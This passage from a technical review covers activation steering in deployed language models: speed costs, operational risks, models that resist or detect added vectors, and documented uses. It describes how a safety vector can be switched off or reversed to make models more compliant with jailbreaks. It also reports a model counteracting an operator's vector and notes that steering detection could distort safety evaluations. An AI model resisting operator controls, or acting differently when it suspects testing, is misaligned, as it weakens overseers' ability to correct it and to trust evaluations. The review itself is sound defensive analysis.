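The arithmetic is negligible compared with the rest of the forward pass, so most of this delay probably comes from interrupting optimised software to add the vector. Other measurements vary accordingly. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), contrastive vectors slowed two small text-generating diffusion models by 0% and 3%. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a 1% delay for gated steering in a model that reads images and text, based on only ten questions. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* reports a much larger delay, with about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering and 10 without it.

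There is less evidence for large models. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama running across four processors and say that steering did not slow it down. But they give no timings with steering on and off, and one table lists layers 35 and 62 for an 8-billion-parameter model that has only 32 layers.

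### What can go wrong in operation

Operators have published very little about steering in live services, so the evidence for operational risks comes from laboratory results and from how the software works.

#### Access

A safeguard that is an added vector disappears when someone sets α to zero, and a negative α may reverse its effect. Fine-tuning can also remove a safeguard from the weights, but that takes data and computation. Anyone allowed to add vectors can also use them to make a model less safe. In tests by Li and colleagues, steering made some models far more compliant with jailbreaks. Checking that the weight file is unaltered would not detect any of these uses of vectors.

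The effect on refusals has been observed in the laboratory, but an attack of this kind on a live service is so far only hypothetical. To guard against it, operators should separate permission to select an approved vector from permission to load a new one. Software that accepts vectors inside a request, such as *vLLM-Lens*, suits researchers, but a public service should remove the field for vectors from customers' requests. Operators should also not rely on a vector alone to prevent serious misuse.

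#### Model updates

A vector is specific to the activations of one model at one layer. If a model update changes the number of entries in h, the addition fails with an error. If the number stays the same, the software can add the old vector without an error even though its direction no longer has the same effect.

Results are mixed on whether a vector keeps working when the model changes. The honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues built still worked on a fine-tuned copy of Llama, so a modest update does not necessarily break a vector. But different models can need very different strengths. Ding and colleagues settled on a strength of 20 for three of their methods on Llama and Qwen, but 2 on Gemma. Operators can guard against mismatches by storing each vector with an identifier for the exact model version, having the server reject any other version, and repeating the tests before approving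 the vector for a new one.

#### A wrong number

The same study used a strength of 1 for contrastive addition and 20 for its other methods on Llama. An operator who swapped the two settings would apply contrastive addition at twenty times its intended strength. The sign is just as easy to get wrong, because some vectors that detect a behaviour well suppress it when added. Laboratory tests have shown the effects of wrong signs and excessive strengths many times, but such an accident in a deployed product is still hypothetical.

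When the server loads a control, it can measure the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models on a fixed set of prompts. A limit on this divergence would catch most errors of scale. With several vectors, the limit has to apply to the divergence they cause together. The limit would not reliably catch a wrong sign, because +α and −α cause almost the same divergence when the change is small. To catch sign errors, the server also needs a few test prompts with a known expected effect, such as ten requests that the steered model should refuse more often.

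#### Untested behaviour

Safety tests before release usually cover the model with no vectors added (α = 0). Each vector, strength and combination creates a different policy, and the original results may not apply to it, since added vectors have repeatedly had side effects on refusals and abilities in laboratory models. An operator can treat each combination of model version, vectors and strengths as a separate release, test it with the serving software that customers will use, and block all other combinations.

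Operators can use logs to determine which policy a user interacted with. Each entry should identify the model version, the vector v, its layer, the strength α and the tokens it acted on. With a gate, α changes from token to token, so the log should record the strength applied at each token as well as the configured value.

#### Switching off a shared server

An off switch must also clear the caches, because steered keys and values can affect later tokens. Some servers save work by reusing cached results when two requests begin with the same text, so one user's steered request could affect another user's unsteered one. This risk is inferred from the cache experiments, and no case has been reported. To prevent it, the server can reuse a cache entry only when the text, vectors and strengths all match. When the operator switches a control off, the server should also stop answers in progress and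 restart them from unsteered text.

### Models that notice or resist a vector

A model may also counteract a vector while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used directions from sparse autoencoders to push models off topic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It did so explicitly in 3.8% of cases, more often than smaller Llama and Gemma models.

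A few on-topic words may have appeared by chance and the model continued from them, but a control for this showed that it did not fully account for the recovery. Setting 26 autoencoder features linked to the recovery to zero reduced the rate at which the model made more than one attempt at an answer by 25%, so the features appear to contribute to the behaviour without explaining all of it.

Resistance could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken a vector that the operator added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot tell the two apart. Explicit recovery is rare, at 3.8%, but the experiments used vectors unrelated to the user's question, so the rate may differ for honesty or refusal vectors. An operator can look for resistance by scoring the ends of long answers as well as their openings.

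Detecting an added vector does not by itself help a model resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. But the training also made models easier to steer away from correct answers on a set of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 22 points.

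A model's ability to detect steering matters most when researchers use steering in tests, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's representations of being tested. A model that detects the intervention might take it as another sign that it is being tested. The fine-tuned models show that a model can detect steering, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a weaker form of this ability in a model without special training. We don't know whether such detection has distorted a real safety evaluation.

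### Documented uses

Few public examples of these controls exist outside research. The best known is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into answers about almost anything. Anthropic exaggerated the behaviour deliberately to demonstrate its interpretability research.

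Xu and colleagues offer a web demonstration and ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, reasoning and personality. They call steering with their software "production-ready", but their evidence consists of speed tests, benchmarks and sample answers. One sample shows that a fixed vector can produce an inappropriate reply when it doesn't suit the conversation. When asked to comfort someone whose dog had died, a model steered towards happiness called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

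Testing models is the clearest practical use so far. Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included steering experiments, and *vLLM-Lens* connects steering to Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations. In both cases, researchers add the vector to learn about the model, and ordinary users never receive the steered answers. It is much harder to find public accounts of commercial services that rely on steering vectors to control what customers see.
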